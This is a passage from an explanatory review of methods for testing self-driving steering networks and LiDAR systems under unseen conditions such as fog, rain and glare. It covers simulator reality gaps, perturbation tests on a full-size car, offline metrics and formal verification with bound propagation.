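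The rule is still sensible for testers with limited time on a track. Stocco and colleagues also suggest running the tests in order of decreasing uncertainty, which avoids a fixed cut-off. But testers should not record a skipped test as a physical pass, because about one in 11 of the skipped tests would have failed.

### One track, low speed and separate networks

All of these results come from one short track, the same one the networks were trained on. Testing on a single layout can leave errors in the simulator undetected. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured the turning radius of a car of the same type and compared it with that of its virtual copy. The simulated radius was 45% too small to the left but only 14% too small to the right. An error like that would be hard to detect on a track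 with one left-hand bend.

The small car's top speed of 1.4 metres per second is a less serious limit than it sounds, at least for reaction time. At that speed, the car covers 2.7 track widths per second. A full-size car in a 3.5-metre lane covers as many lane widths per second at about 34 km/h, so a late command uses up a similar share of the available room.

The small car does not reproduce the physics of a heavy vehicle, such as how its suspension behaves and how its weight shifts in a bend. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap* describes how racing magnifies mismatches between simulation and reality because the margins of stability are tight. Agreement between a simulator and the small car at modest speed on a small track therefore does not show that the simulator would predict a skid. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues also warn that tests on scaled cars do not by themselves show that results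 transfer to full-size vehicles.

The separate training of the networks is harder to discount, because every comparison between the simulator and the physical car also compares two networks with different weights. This would matter even if both had trained on the same images. If a perturbation made only the physical car fail, the cause may have been the real camera, the mechanics or the different network. Training several networks for each setting would have shown how much the difference between networks mattered.

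### One network in both worlds

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco removed several of these problems. They tracked a Donkey Car using motion-capture cameras with an average error of 0.4 millimetres, and repeated each test three to eight times. They also trained a single DAVE-2 network on real images to follow the lane and steer around obstacles, and used it in every test setting.

They compared full simulation, ordinary physical driving and two hybrids. In the first hybrid, which they call vehicle-in-the-loop testing, the physical car moved but the network received only simulated images, rendered from the car's measured position. In the second, called mixed reality, the network received real images with virtual obstacles inserted.

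| Test (failed runs) | Simulation | Physical car, simulated images | Physical car, real images with virtual obstacles | Physical car, real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training room, obstacles on straights | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Training room, obstacle on a bend | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Second room | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

In the training room, every failure in the simulator was a false alarm when an obstacle stood on a bend. Replacing the simulated car with a physical one made no difference, but replacing the simulated images removed every failure. The images therefore caused them, even though the simulator's steering was also inaccurate.

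The second room was itself an unseen condition, one that did not have to be injected. It was larger, with a complicated background, a different floor and narrower lane markings. The physical car completed on average 37% of the track there before failing, while the simulated car finished every run, so the simulator gave false confidence. Lambertenghi and colleagues attribute this to the simulator's static scenery, which did not show the change that the real camera recorded.

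A second driving system, which used depth measurements instead of a steering network, led to the same diagnosis. With the obstacle on the bend, it failed four of eight runs on the physical car and none in simulation. When the researchers gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles, it had no failures on the car or in simulation.

The single network had never trained on simulated images, however, so the simulator itself was an unseen condition for it. Its five failures there may be weak evidence of how well the simulator would serve a network trained to drive in both the simulator and the real world. The success of mixed reality is also less surprising given that most of each image came from the real camera. The study added no fog, blur or noise, so it does not provide a second estimate of the 58% match.

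### Using two simulators together

Stocco and colleagues suggested combining several simulators so that the weaknesses of one do not decide the result. In *Two is Better Than One* (2023), Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues tried this with BeamNG and Udacity, which they call digital siblings. They generated difficult roads in each simulator and also ran them in the other. They grouped the roads by the number and sharpness of their bends, and multiplied the two simulators' failure rates for each group. If a controller fails on 80% of a group's roads in one simulator and none in the other, the combined rate for that group is zero.

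The researchers compared the combined rates from BeamNG and Udacity with those from a third simulator, the virtual Donkey Car. In four of six cases, the combined rates correlated better with the third simulator's than either simulator's rates did alone. For DAVE-2, the correlation was 0.71, against 0.65 for BeamNG and 0.58 for Udacity. When the researchers made all the images look more like those of a real camera, the combined correlations fell to between 0.42 and 0.46. The tests varied only the shape of the road, and the target was also a simulator, so the result does not show that two simulators can predict how a physical car handles fog.

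Biagiola and colleagues describe multiplying the rates as conservative, meaning that it reports a failure only when both simulators agree. That makes sense for deciding how to use limited track time. It is riskier for a safety claim, because it discards failures that only one simulator exposed, and some of those may be real. A cautious tester would treat those failures as unresolved until a physical test confirmed or ruled them out.

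*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) describes a tool that searches for failures by running each candidate road in two simulators and favouring roads where the car fails in both. The researchers counted a failure as valid if it occurred in all three simulators they used. On average, 70% of the failures the tool found were valid, compared with 65% for digital siblings and 47% for searches in one simulator.

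The best pair of simulators depended on the controller, so a developer with a new controller would not know in advance which pair to trust. With BeamNG and Donkey Car, 99% of the failures were valid for DAVE-2 but only 25% for TCP, a model that predicts a path as well as steering commands. With BeamNG and Udacity, 55% were valid for DAVE-2 and 80% for TCP.

"Valid" here also means only that a failure recurs across simulators. Udacity and Donkey Car both run on the Unity game engine, so they may share some errors. Adding simulators cannot correct for something they all leave out. If none had reproduced the visual differences of the second room, they could all have predicted that the car would get round it.

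## Perturbing the live sensors of a full-size car

A scaled car on an indoor track can expose errors in a simulator, but it is light, slow and drives alone. In a 2026 road study, Lambertenghi and colleagues altered the live sensor data of a Volkswagen Passat while it drove itself past parked cars on a public street. They describe their work as the first software engineering study to compare camera and laser-scanner perturbations at several levels of testing with a full-size vehicle.

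### The street and the two driving systems

The two-way street is 450 metres long, with three bends, no lane markings and a speed limit of 30 km/h. Parked cars partly block the right-hand lane. The Passat drove at a constant 20 km/h.

The researchers tested two driving systems. One is a steering network, modelled on DAVE-2, that receives only camera images. They trained it on 292,000 images from 150 drives and perturbed its camera input on a shorter stretch of the street with two bends.

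The other system, Autoware Mini, uses LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures the distance to surrounding surfaces and outputs a cloud of points. Autoware Mini removes the ground points, uses a geometric rule to group the rest into clusters, draws a box around each cluster and plans a path that avoids the boxes. No part of its perception learns from data, so it is not a neural steering controller, and no condition can be "unseen" for it in the sense of missing from its training set. Its results are a useful comparison but not evidence about neural networks.

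The study covers 72 perturbations, 41 for camera images and 31 for LiDAR scans. (The paper gives some camera results as fractions of 42, but only 41 camera perturbations appear in its results, and the slip does not affect the conclusions.)

The researchers first applied every perturbation to a 128-second recording and compared each system's output with its output on the unaltered data. Next, in a hardware-in-the-loop test, they replayed recorded sensor data through the car's own computers and timed each perturbation. Perturbations that were fast enough went on to a vehicle-in-the-loop test, in which the car drove while software altered its live sensor stream. (In the 2025 study of small cars, the same term meant a moving car whose network received simulated images.)

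### Which perturbations were fast enough

The camera delivers an image about every 33 milliseconds and the LiDAR a scan every 200, so each perturbation had to finish within that time. Five camera perturbations were too slow: rain took 40 milliseconds on average, Poisson noise 48, phase scrambling 124, fog 288 and zoom blur 290. The steering network therefore never drove in fog, although fog is a standard example of an unseen condition. The same library's fog filter had met the limit in simulation, so the larger images from the car's camera probably slowed it down.

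Of the 31 LiDAR perturbations, 11 missed the limit, including all six detailed models of snow, rain and fog. The slowest snow model needed 36 seconds for a single scan. To replace these models, Lambertenghi and colleagues wrote cheaper ones, which keep a point at distance d with probability

P(d) = e^(−αd)

and delete it otherwise. The value of α sets the strength of the weather. The software also adds some false points close to the car, to imitate reflections from droplets or flakes. The cheap fog took 1.7 milliseconds per scan.

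For a visibility of 100 metres, the driving dataset *FogDrive* (2026) uses an α of 0.03 per metre. With this value, P at 20 metres is e^(−0.6), or 0.55. A parked car that reflects 200 points in clear air would keep about 110, which is plenty to form a cluster. At 50 metres P falls to 0.22, so a car that reflects 20 points in clear air would keep four or five on average. That number changes at random from scan to scan, so the car may form a cluster in one scan and disappear in the next.

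Real fog weakens the laser light on the way out and again on the way back, so the FogDrive model multiplies the strength of each return by e^(−2αd), which is 0.30 at 20 metres. A weakened return may still be detected. In physically based models such as the one in *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection* (2021), the outcome depends on how strong the return was in clear air. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) explains that a distant object vanishes if its return becomes too weak to detect, and that a phantom point appears nearer the car if the fog reflects more light than the object. A shiny number plate may therefore remain visible where a dark bumper disappears, although the survival formula gives both the same chance of remaining.

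Nobody calibrated the simpler models against real weather, and they do not match the detailed ones in strength. At its most severe level, the simpler fog left 52% of the original detections in the recording, compared with 73% and 87% for the two detailed fog models. The researchers call the simpler versions of fog and rain "more effective", meaning more damaging. The car failed in the simpler fog at all three levels, but this may be because that fog is harsher than the models it replaced.

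### Could the delay itself change the driving?

At 20 km/h, the car travels 11 centimetres in 20 milliseconds. The slowest camera perturbation used on the road took 16 milliseconds on average, during which the car would travel 9 centimetres. The slowest LiDAR perturbation took 128 milliseconds, enough time to travel 71 centimetres.

Experiments with small cars suggest how much delay a network can tolerate. Tampuu, Uduste and Roosild (2023), in *Combating the effects of speed and delays in end-to-end self-driving*, argue that the important quantity is delay multiplied by speed, because this is how far the car travels before it acts on an image. Their 1:10-scale car, which had learned to drive at about 2 metres per second, could still drive at that speed with a computing delay of 24 or 49 milliseconds, but not with 74. Its limit was therefore between 10 and 15 centimetres of travel, on a track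 70 to 80 centimetres wide.

Late steering commands caused at least part of the failure at 74 milliseconds. The added delay also reduced the number of steering decisions per second, which could have contributed, but a second network, trained to output the command needed 50 milliseconds later, coped with the same delay at the same decision rate.

In *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving*, Couto, Antonelo and Zipperer (2026) added delay to a simulated copy of a small car. A delay of 27 milliseconds raised the average cross-track error by about 10%, and the car stayed on its route even at 300 milliseconds. Their physical car drives itself at only 0.15 metres per second, so it travels 4.5 centimetres in 300 milliseconds. In *SWIFT* (2026), a larger driving model tested in the CARLA simulator lost only a little performance at a delay of 100 milliseconds,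 scoring 75.6, but its score fell to 50.2 at 500 milliseconds and 11.3 at 1,000.

The limit that Tampuu and colleagues found on the small track would scale up to roughly 40 to 60 centimetres in a lane 3 metres wide. By this rough comparison, the camera delays on the Passat were harmless, but some of the LiDAR delays were long enough to matter.

Lambertenghi and colleagues do not describe a zero-strength run, in which the data would take just as long to pass through the same software but come out unaltered. The interception program itself added at most 0.71 milliseconds for camera images and 2.5 milliseconds for LiDAR scans, but these figures do not show how the car drives with the full delay.

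The delay from applying the perturbations can't explain most of the camera failures. Gaussian noise took the longest of the camera perturbations on the road, yet the car completed the route with it at full strength. Three of the most harmful camera perturbations (cutout, false colour and sample pairing, which blends in a second image) each took less than 1 millisecond on average.

Deleting whole regions of the LiDAR scan took 114 milliseconds, and the car completed the route even with the deletion at full strength. Adding Gaussian or uniform noise to the points on nearby objects took 109 and 115 milliseconds, respectively, and the car failed at every noise level. Since the delays were almost equal, the noise is more likely than the delay to have caused the failures, although each level was tested only once.

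A better approach would be to treat delay itself as a perturbation. *FaultGene* (2026) describes a hardware-in-the-loop system that adds controlled delays to the sensor streams. On the road, testers could delay unaltered images by increasing amounts until the car leaves its lane. They would then know how much of the time limit a perturbation can safely use.

### Working down from level 5

The researchers began each camera perturbation at level 5, went down a level only after a failure and stopped at the first success.

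Of the 36 camera perturbations that were fast enough, 21 caused no failure at level 5, so the car drove only one run with each. The other 15 needed two to five runs each. This makes 72 camera runs in total, compared with 180 if the car had driven all five levels with every perturbation.

The saving depends on a single success being reliable and on a weaker perturbation never being more dangerous than a stronger one. If the car had an even chance of failing at level 4, this procedure would stop there half the time and report level 4 as passed. The second assumption is false when failures occur at middle intensities, as discussed under formal verification. The recorded images had already given some reason to doubt it, because three perturbations that passed at level 5 had changed the steering more at a lower level.

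Starting at full strength also produces the most violent behaviour first, which is a drawback on a street with parked cars. A more cautious order would start at level 1 and stop at the first failure. It would take more runs, but the car would never drive above the level where it first failed.

### How the car failed

Adding up the outcomes at each level gives 36 failed runs for each system, but the types of failure differ.

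| Type of failure | Camera network | LiDAR system |
|---|---|---|
| Erratic start | 12 | 0 |
| Oversteer | 12 | 0 |
| Understeer | 5 | 5 |
| Collision | 7 | 30 |
| Departure from the lane on a straight | 0 | 1 |
| All | 36 | 36 |

A damaged image can make the camera network turn the wheel sharply to one side at once. With snowflakes at levels 2 to 5, the wheel swung so much that the run could not begin. Autoware Mini never failed in this way, and its runs began normally and usually ended in a collision. Six of the 20 LiDAR perturbations tried on the road caused failures even at the weakest level, whereas the camera network could handle at least one level of every camera perturbation.

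The LiDAR collisions are surprising because Autoware Mini rarely failed to detect nearby vehicles. In successful runs, it detected vehicles within 5 metres at least 94% of the time. But the researchers noticed that vehicles sometimes disappeared for a few scans and then came back, which an average over the whole run doesn't show. At 20 km/h the car travels 1.1 metres between scans, so if a parked car goes undetected for three scans, the planner works without it for more than 3 metres. The planner may also keep changing its path as an obstacle repeatedly disappears and reappears.

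Lambertenghi and colleagues define a collision as contact with a stationary obstacle, but they do not describe a safety driver or explain how they ended a failing run. They are unlikely to have let the Passat hit parked cars on a public street dozens of times, so someone probably stepped in when contact seemed imminent. If so, the collision counts depend partly on that person's judgement.

An earlier study was clearer on this point. In *LiDAR-as-Camera for End-to-End Driving*, Tampuu, Aidla and colleagues (2022) drove a Lexus on narrow rally roads in Estonia and counted an intervention whenever the safety driver saw danger and forcibly turned the steering wheel. In one session, a missing software setting accidentally swapped red and blue in the live camera images. Four networks still drove, but needed an intervention every 0.7 to 1.2 kilometres, compared with every 1.2 to 4.2 kilometres with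 the correct colours. The two sessions took place in different seasons, which may explain some of the difference. In the Passat, false colours led to collisions at levels 3, 4 and 5.

The researchers also measured the quality of successful runs, using cross-track error and steering jitter. Glass blur produced the largest average cross-track error of any successful camera run, 1.29 metres. They interpret this as degraded driving, but they give no cross-track error for unperturbed runs on the same stretch. In later runs along the whole street, the same network averaged 1.18 metres with unaltered images, more than in 34 of the 36 successful perturbed runs. The longer route and different parked cars may explain the higher error, but without a matching baseline it is unclear whether glass blur made the car's path any worse.

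### Did the recording predict the failures?

The researchers had measured how much each perturbation changed the steering commands on the recording, so they could check whether larger changes went with more failures on the road. They ranked the conditions (each a perturbation at one level) by offline error and by failure rate, then computed the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. This is Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, which is 1 when the two orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

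For the camera network, ρ was 0.56, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.64. Lambertenghi and colleagues call this association moderate. None of the five conditions with the highest offline error was among the five with the highest failure rate. The researchers conclude that offline tests give only limited guidance about performance on the road.

The lack of overlap is weaker evidence than it seems. With about one run per condition, each failure rate is either 0 or 100%, so all 36 failed conditions tie for first place and the "top five" depends on how the researchers broke the tie. The five conditions with the highest offline error probably all failed too, because the perturbations that changed the steering most caused failures at several levels. If they did, five failed conditions picked at random would still have a 45% chance of including none of them.

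Ties also limit ρ. If half the conditions fail, ρ cannot exceed about 0.87, even when every failed condition has a higher offline error than every passed one. If a fifth fail, the maximum is about 0.69. The narrow confidence interval suggests that the researchers used more than the 72 conditions they drove. They may have counted the undriven lower levels as passes, which would give 180 conditions, a fifth of them failures. In that case, a ρ of 0.56 would be quite close to the maximum of about 0.69.

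A simpler comparison also makes the recording look more useful. Rank the 36 camera perturbations by their highest offline error at any level and split them into two halves:

| Highest offline error | Perturbations | Caused a failure on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Upper half | 18 | 13 |
| Lower half | 18 | 2 |

The seven perturbations with the highest offline error all caused failures, but so did two in the lower half of the ranking. Pixelation ended a run after 72% of the route, and a high-pass filter led to a collision after 96%. The filter's offline error was only 0.10 and hardly changed with intensity. The recording was therefore a fairly good guide to which perturbations to try first, but it could not replace the drive.

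Conversely, some perturbations with high error did not make the car fail. It completed the route with synthetic raindrops at level 5, although they had the eighth-highest error of the 36. It also passed with histogram equalisation, which redistributes the brightness in an image, but its steering jittered more than in any other successful camera run.

These results are much better than those of Ul Haq and colleagues, whose networks failed most of the driving tests that they had passed on images. One likely reason is that the two studies measured different errors. Ul Haq and colleagues measured how far a network's steering angle was from the correct one, while the offline error here measures how far a perturbation moves the commands of a network that can already complete the street, which is closer to what testers need to know in the second stage.

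For LiDAR, the offline measure was the share of objects the system still detected after the perturbation, and it correlated less strongly with failure (0.40). Randomly thinning the point cloud removed up to 35% of the detections without causing a failure, but impulse noise caused failures at all three levels while removing no more than about 5%. The average number of detections predicts failure poorly if a brief gap in detection at the wrong moment is enough to cause a collision.

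The rally-road study by Tampuu and colleagues found a stronger relationship. Over 17 drives, average steering error on recordings correlated at −0.76 with the distance driven per intervention. The smoothness of the commands predicted that distance almost as well, at −0.72. The drives included several networks, swapped colours and a LiDAR moved to another part of the roof. Such large differences in quality are easier to detect offline than small ones.

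Most other studies examine whether offline scores can rank different networks rather than different conditions. Codevilla and colleagues recommended two measures for ranking networks in 2018. In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025), Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar tested both on 82 networks in more complex CARLA traffic and found correlations of only 0.22 and 0.56 with the driving score. Giving more weight to errors on images where the network was uncertain raised the correlation to 0.69. The team also tested small physical cars but left full-size vehicles to future work.

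### Real rain, mud and sun

In the last part of the road study, Lambertenghi and colleagues fine-tuned the steering network on perturbed images. They made one altered copy of each training image, choosing the perturbation and level at random, and kept the originals. They then drove the original and fine-tuned networks along the whole street, three times in each condition. This time the disturbances were real, including mud on the windscreen.

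| Condition | Original network | Fine-tuned network |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 3 of 3 completed | 3 of 3 |
| Wet ground | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Sun glare | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

In the four difficult conditions, the original network completed one of its 12 runs and the fine-tuned network completed all 12. The researchers alternated between the two networks, so a gradual change in the light or the parked cars is unlikely to explain the difference.

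Three runs per condition can support the claim that one network was better than the other only when the conditions are combined. If fine-tuning had no effect, a result of three completed runs to none in the expected direction would still occur by chance one time in 20, and the three-to-one result on wet ground one time in five. The difference across all 12 pairs of runs would occur by chance about once in 200,000 times, but this figure assumes independent runs, and three drives with the same mud on the same windscreen are not independent. The most cautious count treats each condition as a single comparison. The fine-tuned network did better in all four, which would happen by chance one time in 16.

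The runs provide much less evidence about how reliable the fine-tuned network is. By the zero-failure formula, three failure-free runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%, and 12 with a rate of up to 22%.

It is also uncertain why the network improved. As in the 2025 benchmark, the researchers report no network that received the same extra training on clear images. The fine-tuned network also drove slightly closer to the reference path in nominal conditions, so part of the gain may be unrelated to bad weather. Raindrops and sun glare were not entirely new to it, because the training perturbations included synthetic versions of both. Wet ground had no direct counterpart among the perturbations, so it is the best test of a new condition, but it was also the condition in which the original network did best.

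The original network's results in rain suggest that tests with synthetic perturbations can miss real failures. The network completed its route with synthetic raindrops at full strength, but with real raindrops on the car it failed all three runs, between 35% and 61% of the way along the street. The routes and days differed, and the synthetic test was a single run. Even so, a tester who relied on the synthetic drops would have concluded that the network could handle rain. In sun glare, the network failed both the synthetic and real tests.

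### What one street can show

The Passat's 149 test runs covered at most 67 kilometres, which would take less than three and a half hours at 20 km/h. The researchers report more than 48 hours of driving over several months, so most of that time went on something other than the test runs. All of the runs took place on one street, the same one used to train the steering network. The training drives were in autumn and the tests in winter, and the parked cars changed from day to day, so the network could not simply repeat a memorised path, but its training had included every bend.

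The failures were also concentrated in a few places. Lambertenghi and colleagues mapped where the camera runs ended and found five clusters, three in the middle of the route. Many different perturbations caused oversteer at the same spot. That spot may be so difficult for this network that almost any disturbance makes it fail there. On a street without such a spot, fewer perturbations might have caused failures, and in a different order.

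Repeating the runs would have shown how much of the result was luck. When Tampuu and colleagues drove the same network over the same route on the rally roads twice at night, it needed eight interventions on the first drive and three on the second. In daylight it needed two on one day and none on the next. Three runs at the levels around the first failure would help most, because the outcome there is least certain.

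The low speed also limits the test, and its effect is hard to predict. In the experiments with 1:10-scale cars, Tampuu and colleagues trained one network on slow laps and another on fast ones. In ten laps at its own speed, the slow network never hit a wall, but at the higher speed it hit one ten times. The fast network hit a wall twice at its own speed and 16 times at the lower one, because it turned into the bends too early. Driving slowly is safer, but it can make a network look worse than it is. The Passat's results at 20 km/h therefore do not show how it would do at the street's limit of 30 km/h, and they might not be a cautious estimate.

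## Formal verification of the conditions between the tests

Because the testers of the Volkswagen worked down from full strength, the car never drove 108 of the 180 combinations of camera perturbation and level. Even driving all five levels would leave gaps, such as fog with a strength between levels 3 and 4. Formal verification can cover such gaps by calculation. A program takes a mathematically described range of inputs and computes limits that the network's output cannot exceed anywhere in that range. Ghalan and colleagues, whose laps in CARLA were described earlier, used it to examine every strength of fog, darkness and low sun between clear weather and each condition at full strength.

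### How bound propagation works

The usual method is bound propagation. It starts with a range of inputs, computes the range of values the first layer can produce, and uses that as the input range for the next layer, continuing to the output. Most of a network's arithmetic is multiplication and addition, which are easy to apply to ranges. Units such as the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, are harder to handle.

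A toy network with one ReLU shows both the method and its main weakness. Let s be the strength of fog, from 0 to 1, and let u be the resulting change in steering, in degrees:

h = max(0, s − 0.5)

u = s − 2h

In clear air (s = 0), u is 0. At s = 0.5, h is still 0 and u is 0.5. In full fog, h is 0.5 and u is again 0, so someone who tested only clear air and full fog would wrongly conclude that fog has no effect.

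Bound propagation in its simplest form goes as follows:

1. Since s lies between 0 and 1, s − 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and h lies between 0 and 0.5.
2. Since 2h lies between 0 and 1, u lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 1 − 0 = 1.

The true range of u is 0 to 0.5, so the computed range is correct but much too wide. Step 2 combined s = 0 with h = 0.5, which cannot occur together.

CROWN, the method that Ghalan and colleagues used, reduces this error by tracking how each unit depends on the input. It bounds each ReLU between two straight lines. Here h lies between 0 and s/2, so u lies between s − 2(s/2) = 0 and s, which gives a range of 0 to 1. Splitting the input range at s = 0.5 removes the rest of the error. In the lower half u equals s, and in the upper half it equals 1 − s, so both halves give a range of 0 to 0.5.

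The computed range can be wider than the true one but never narrower. If the tolerance in this example were 0.6 degrees, the uncut range would fail to certify a network that is in fact within tolerance. A refusal may therefore be due to a loose bound, whereas a certificate, if the software is correct, cannot be. (In this literature, "certified" means only that the bound stayed within a chosen limit. It does not mean that a regulator approved anything.)

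The networks in the study have between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLUs. Ghalan and colleagues split the range of strengths into 16 pieces at each position on the road. With only four pieces, one of their bounds was 1.07 times the tolerance, too high for a certificate. A more elaborate version of CROWN took far longer to run and hardly improved the results.

For some sets of inputs, a network's output can be computed exactly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) shows how to do this for a ReLU network at every point on a straight line between two inputs, often within seconds for networks with more than 60,000 units. Sotoudeh and Thakur tried the method on a network that advises aircraft how to avoid collisions. Along one line of situations where the advice was otherwise "weak left", they found a stretch of "strong left" that fell between the sample points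 of an ordinary test.

### Describing fog with one number

Verification studies often consider every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a set amount. A limit large enough to include a night-time image would also include many images that no camera could produce, so a bound on that set reveals little about driving at night. Ghalan and colleagues used a much smaller set:

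x(s) = x_clear + s(x_cond − x_clear), with s between 0 and 1

Here x_clear and x_cond are images from exactly the same camera position, one in clear weather and one with the condition at full strength. At intermediate strengths, each pixel is a weighted mix of the two. The verifier then has to cover only one unknown number, the strength, instead of thousands of pixels. The study needed a simulator to produce these image pairs, because two real drives never repeat the same camera positions exactly.

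The researchers had first tried a standard physical formula for fog. It reproduced the road in CARLA's foggy images fairly well, accounting for about 85% of the variation, but the network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to the simulator's. Any library of image filters could have this problem, because a filter can look like fog to a person and still affect the steering differently. They also gave up on rain, because CARLA renders it with random changes over time that a blend of two images cannot represent.

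The researchers trained two networks for each road, a highway and an arterial road. One was trained only on clear weather, and the other on clear weather, fog, night and low sun. All four are small copies of larger networks, which the researchers did not verify because bounds take more computation for larger networks.

### The steering tolerance

To decide how large a change in steering is acceptable, Ghalan and colleagues turned around the offset formula given earlier for recorded images. The largest steady steering error that keeps the car in its lane for T seconds is

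Δδ = 2Ly / v²T²

where L is the wheelbase, y the room on each side and v the speed. With the values for their simulated Tesla and T = 1.85 seconds, this gives 0.0147 radians, or 0.84 degrees. The networks express steering as a fraction of 70 degrees, which makes the tolerance 0.0120.

T is how long a steering error lasts before the car either corrects it or leaves the lane. The researchers fitted T on the highway, using the steering bias at which laps began to fail, and kept the same value for the arterial.

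The formula concerns a steady error, so the researchers compared the tolerance with an average instead of with the worst single image. On the arterial, they used 133 positions about 14 metres apart. At each one, the verifier bounds how far the condition can move the steering command away from the same network's command on the clear image. It then averages these changes over the lap. The network receives a certificate if the average stays within 0.0120 in either direction for every possible choice of strengths, even if the strength differs at every position. (An earlier version used the worst single position, and it rejected networks that drove cleanly.)

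The comparison is with the network's own clear-weather command, so a certificate is no evidence that this command is good. The nominal laps are still needed to test that.

### The verdicts

Each cell below gives the result of driving the full condition, followed by the verifier's verdict.

| Network | Clear | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, trained on clear weather | passed, certified* | passed, certified | failed, refused | failed, refused |
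| Highway, trained on all four | passed, certified* | passed, certified | passed, certified | passed, certified |
| Arterial, trained on clear weather | passed, certified* | failed, refused | failed, refused | failed, refused |
| Arterial, trained on all four | passed, certified* | passed, refused | passed, refused | passed, certified |

*Vacuous. The clear image is the reference, so the change from it is zero by definition.

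Twelve cases remain after excluding the vacuous certificates. The verification and driving test results agree in ten of them, and no network left its lane in a condition for which it had a certificate.

That record is weaker evidence than it seems, because only five certificates are informative. Four of those are for the highway, where the researchers had chosen T to fit the driving results. The fifth is for low sun on the arterial, where the car used all of its 2.19 feet of room. With the same network at night, the car drifted at most 1.00 foot, but the verifier did not certify the network for that condition. So on the arterial, the certificates did not identify the conditions in which the car had the most room to spare.

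### When the worst strength is in the middle

The main finding is that the arterial network trained on clear weather exceeded the limit on average steering bias at intermediate strengths of fog and low sun, both unseen conditions. At full strength, its bias was only 0.69 times the limit in fog and 0.37 times in low sun, so a verifier that checked only full strength would have certified both. The bias reached 1.01 times the limit at s = 0.41 in fog and 1.87 times at s = 0.60 in low sun. In the driving test, the car left its lane on every lap in both conditions.

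The driving results do not support Ghalan and colleagues' conclusion that the failure lay "between the test cases", because the team drove the car only at full strength, never at 0.41 or 0.60. At full strength the average bias was within tolerance, so the peak at intermediate strengths cannot have caused the failed laps. The car left its lane on those laps even though its average bias was only 0.37 of the limit, which counts against the average as a measure of safety. Nobody knows yet whether the car would do even worse at the intermediate strengths, but the researchers plan to test this.

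The fog peak of 1.01 is also only just over the limit, and it would fall within tolerance if T were 1.83 seconds instead of 1.85. The low-sun peak exceeds the limit by a much wider margin.

The calculation still gives good reason to doubt that harm always grows with intensity. In the toy network, a unit that becomes active only in thicker fog can offset the effect of thinner fog. But on the highway, full strength was the worst single strength in all six cases, so the pattern depends on the network, the road or both. The recorded images from the Volkswagen, described earlier, suggest the same for three perturbations.

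Driving tests in traffic provide more direct counterexamples. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes "irrational safety failures", in which an autopilot handles a critical situation but fails a less critical version of it. All four AI autopilots in the study failed this way in one or two types of scenario, with frequencies from 1.7% to 7.3%. These tests varied the traffic and not the image, so they do not show how often this happens with fog.

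A pass at full strength is evidence about that strength only. Testers who then skip the lower strengths are assuming that the controller would pass there too, and they should say so in their report. They can check this assumption with little effort by using recorded frames to compute the change in steering at many strengths, then driving at the strength with the largest change as well as at full strength. Since recorded frames are an imperfect guide to driving, they should also test one or two intermediate strengths chosen at random.

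### Why two networks that drove cleanly were refused

The arterial network trained on all four conditions completed its laps in fog and at night but received neither certificate from the verifier. The two tests covered different sets of conditions, since each lap has the same fog along the whole road, while verification also includes fog that changes at every position.

Suppose a road has only two positions. At the first, fog changes the steering by 2 units at half strength and by nothing at full strength. At the second, these effects are reversed. A lap driven entirely at half strength or entirely at full strength has an average change of 1. If the fog is at half strength at the first position and at full strength at the second, the average is 2. With a tolerance of 1.5, the car passes both constant-strength laps, but the verifier does not issue a certificate because the mixed case exceeds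 the tolerance.

In the real cases, the researchers found combinations of strengths that produced average biases of 1.18 times the limit in fog and 1.21 times at night. These biases come from the network's own steering commands, so loose bounds do not explain the refusals.

Whether this standard is too strict depends on the condition. Fog comes in patches, so a strength that varies along the road is in one way more realistic than a uniform one. But drivers will not meet fog that changes every 14 metres, always to whichever strength pushes the steering furthest in the same direction. Limiting how much the strength can change between neighbouring positions would be a reasonable compromise.

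Ghalan and colleagues stress that ten strengths at each of 133 positions make 10¹³³ combinations, far too many to drive or sample, but finding the worst one takes only 10 × 133 = 1,330 runs of the network on stored images. This is because the result is an average and the strength at one position does not affect the others, so the worst combination consists of the worst strength at each position. The verifier also covers the strengths between those ten.

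### What a certificate leaves out

The image family contains blends of clear and foggy images, which differ from images of thinner fog. If full fog leaves a distant lane marking with 4% of its contrast, a half-and-half blend leaves it with 52%. Fog of half the density leaves it with only 20%, if contrast falls exponentially with fog density, as in the standard formula. A blend of day and night is even stranger, because it combines weakened daylight with faint headlights. A blend strength of 0.41 therefore does not correspond to any particular visibility, and a certificate for all blends does not cover all fog densities.

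The choice of T also matters more than the study suggests, because the tolerance is proportional to 1/T². Ghalan and colleagues say that every highway verdict holds across a range of T that includes 1.5 seconds, roughly the reaction time found in studies of surprised drivers, but they make no such claim for the arterial. With T at 1.5 seconds, the tolerance would be 52% larger and the biases of 1.18 and 1.21 would become 0.78 and 0.80, so the two refused cases would probably have received certificates.

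Averaging the errors is the most serious weakness. In figures for a single strength, such as the 0.37 for low sun, errors to the left and right can cancel, although either might take the car out of its lane. The full certificate avoids this because the verifier can set the strength to zero wherever an error would offset others. But a short, severe error can still be averaged out over a long lap. An error of ten times the tolerance, or 8.4 degrees, would take the car out of its lane in about 0.6 seconds. If fog caused that error at 13 consecutive positions, a stretch of about 185 metres, and had no effect anywhere else, the average would be 0.98 times the limit and the network would be certified.

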